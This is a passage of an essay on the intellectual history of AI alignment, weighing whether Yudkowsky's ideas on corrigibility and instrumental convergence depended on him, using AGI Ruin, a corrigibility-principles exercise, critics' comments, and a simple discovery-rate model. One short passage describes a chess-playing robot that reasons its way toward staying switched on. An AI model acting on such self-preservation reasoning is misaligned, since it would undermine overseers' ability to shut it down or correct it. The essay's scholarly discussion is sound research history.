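Yudkowsky has argued that the field depended heavily on him. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he wrote that he had worked these things out "using the null string as input", meaning without anyone persuading him. He considered the ability to write such a list unprompted the mark of a real alignment researcher. Apparently nobody else had written one during the roughly five years he left the task undone, and he concluded that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that".

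He qualified this in the comments. He said his string had been nearly empty of unusual social inputs, but he had learned from the writings of Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Vernor Vinge and others that the subject was important. So he claimed to have found the answers himself, but acknowledged that he had help finding the question.

His best evidence is that, within the circle, he stated the general form of convergence six years before Omohundro and the idea of an uncertain goal fifteen years before the off-switch game. But his 2022 list concerns the difficulty of alignment in general, so the lack of a rival list is weak evidence about who else could have discovered the four results.

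It is also weak evidence about the list in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) that the top-rated comment claimed many others could have written something like it. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the comment, added that no two people would choose the same points for an overview, and that he, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea. Another commenter suggested that people such as Christiano and Soares could have written the list but thought they had better things to do. A third had made a somewhat similar list, and had argued as early as 2004 against the Singularity Institute's plan to build a safe AI.

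These replies are better evidence that others in Yudkowsky's circle could have come up with the ideas without him than that people outside it could have. Hubinger, Garrabrant and Soares all worked at MIRI, and the 2004 commenter had posted on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded.

Yudkowsky then tested this directly by asking readers to write down principles of corrigibility before he published his own, which he planned to draft in an afternoon. As far as he knew, he had invented all such principles except two, one of which he credited to Jessica Taylor. Jan Kulveit listed fifteen in about 40 minutes, including a penalty for acquiring resources and an AI that is unsure of its task and asks people about it. Another reader expanded his answer into a separate post, *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled*.

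The test shows that a well-read person can produce such principles quickly, but Kulveit had years of published work to draw on, and one of his headings refers to "instrumental convergent goals". The test can't show whether he would have thought of them in 2001. One commenter objected that a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction for thinking about such a system. Christiano, an alignment researcher, did not find the exercise very useful and expected people to judge the entries by taste. Yudkowsky did not put much value on being first here. He wrote that ideas such as "low impact" had always seemed easy to propose and much harder to make work.

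That remark comes close to the view that the ideas are easy to reach once someone asks what a capable goal-seeking machine would do. The chess robot example supports this view, since a few lines of arithmetic show that a robot whose goal is to win games has a reason to stay switched on.

But an idea that is easy to understand can still go undiscovered for a long time. Two examples came up in the 2024 discussion. Doctors had listened to the body for millennia before René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816. A participant also recalled, with some doubt about the details, that Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute once had every component of a model of alien civilisations but didn't think to combine them, and that Robin Hanson and others did so some years later.

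Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, gives a reason to expect such gaps in alignment. He disputes Yudkowsky's picture of how research works and argues that society has put very little total effort into the problem, so he thinks MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is not much evidence that none exists. By the same argument, if almost nobody was working on a question, the lack of answers from other researchers is not much evidence that it was hard.

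How soon an idea is discovered depends on how many people take up the question as well as on how hard it is. Suppose each person who spends a year on a question has a 20% chance of answering it. If one person takes it up every five years, the average wait is 25 years. If ten people take it up every year, the average wait is six months. So the prediction about AI may have been easy to reach but still have depended, in 2001 and 2007, on the few people who thought the question was worth asking.
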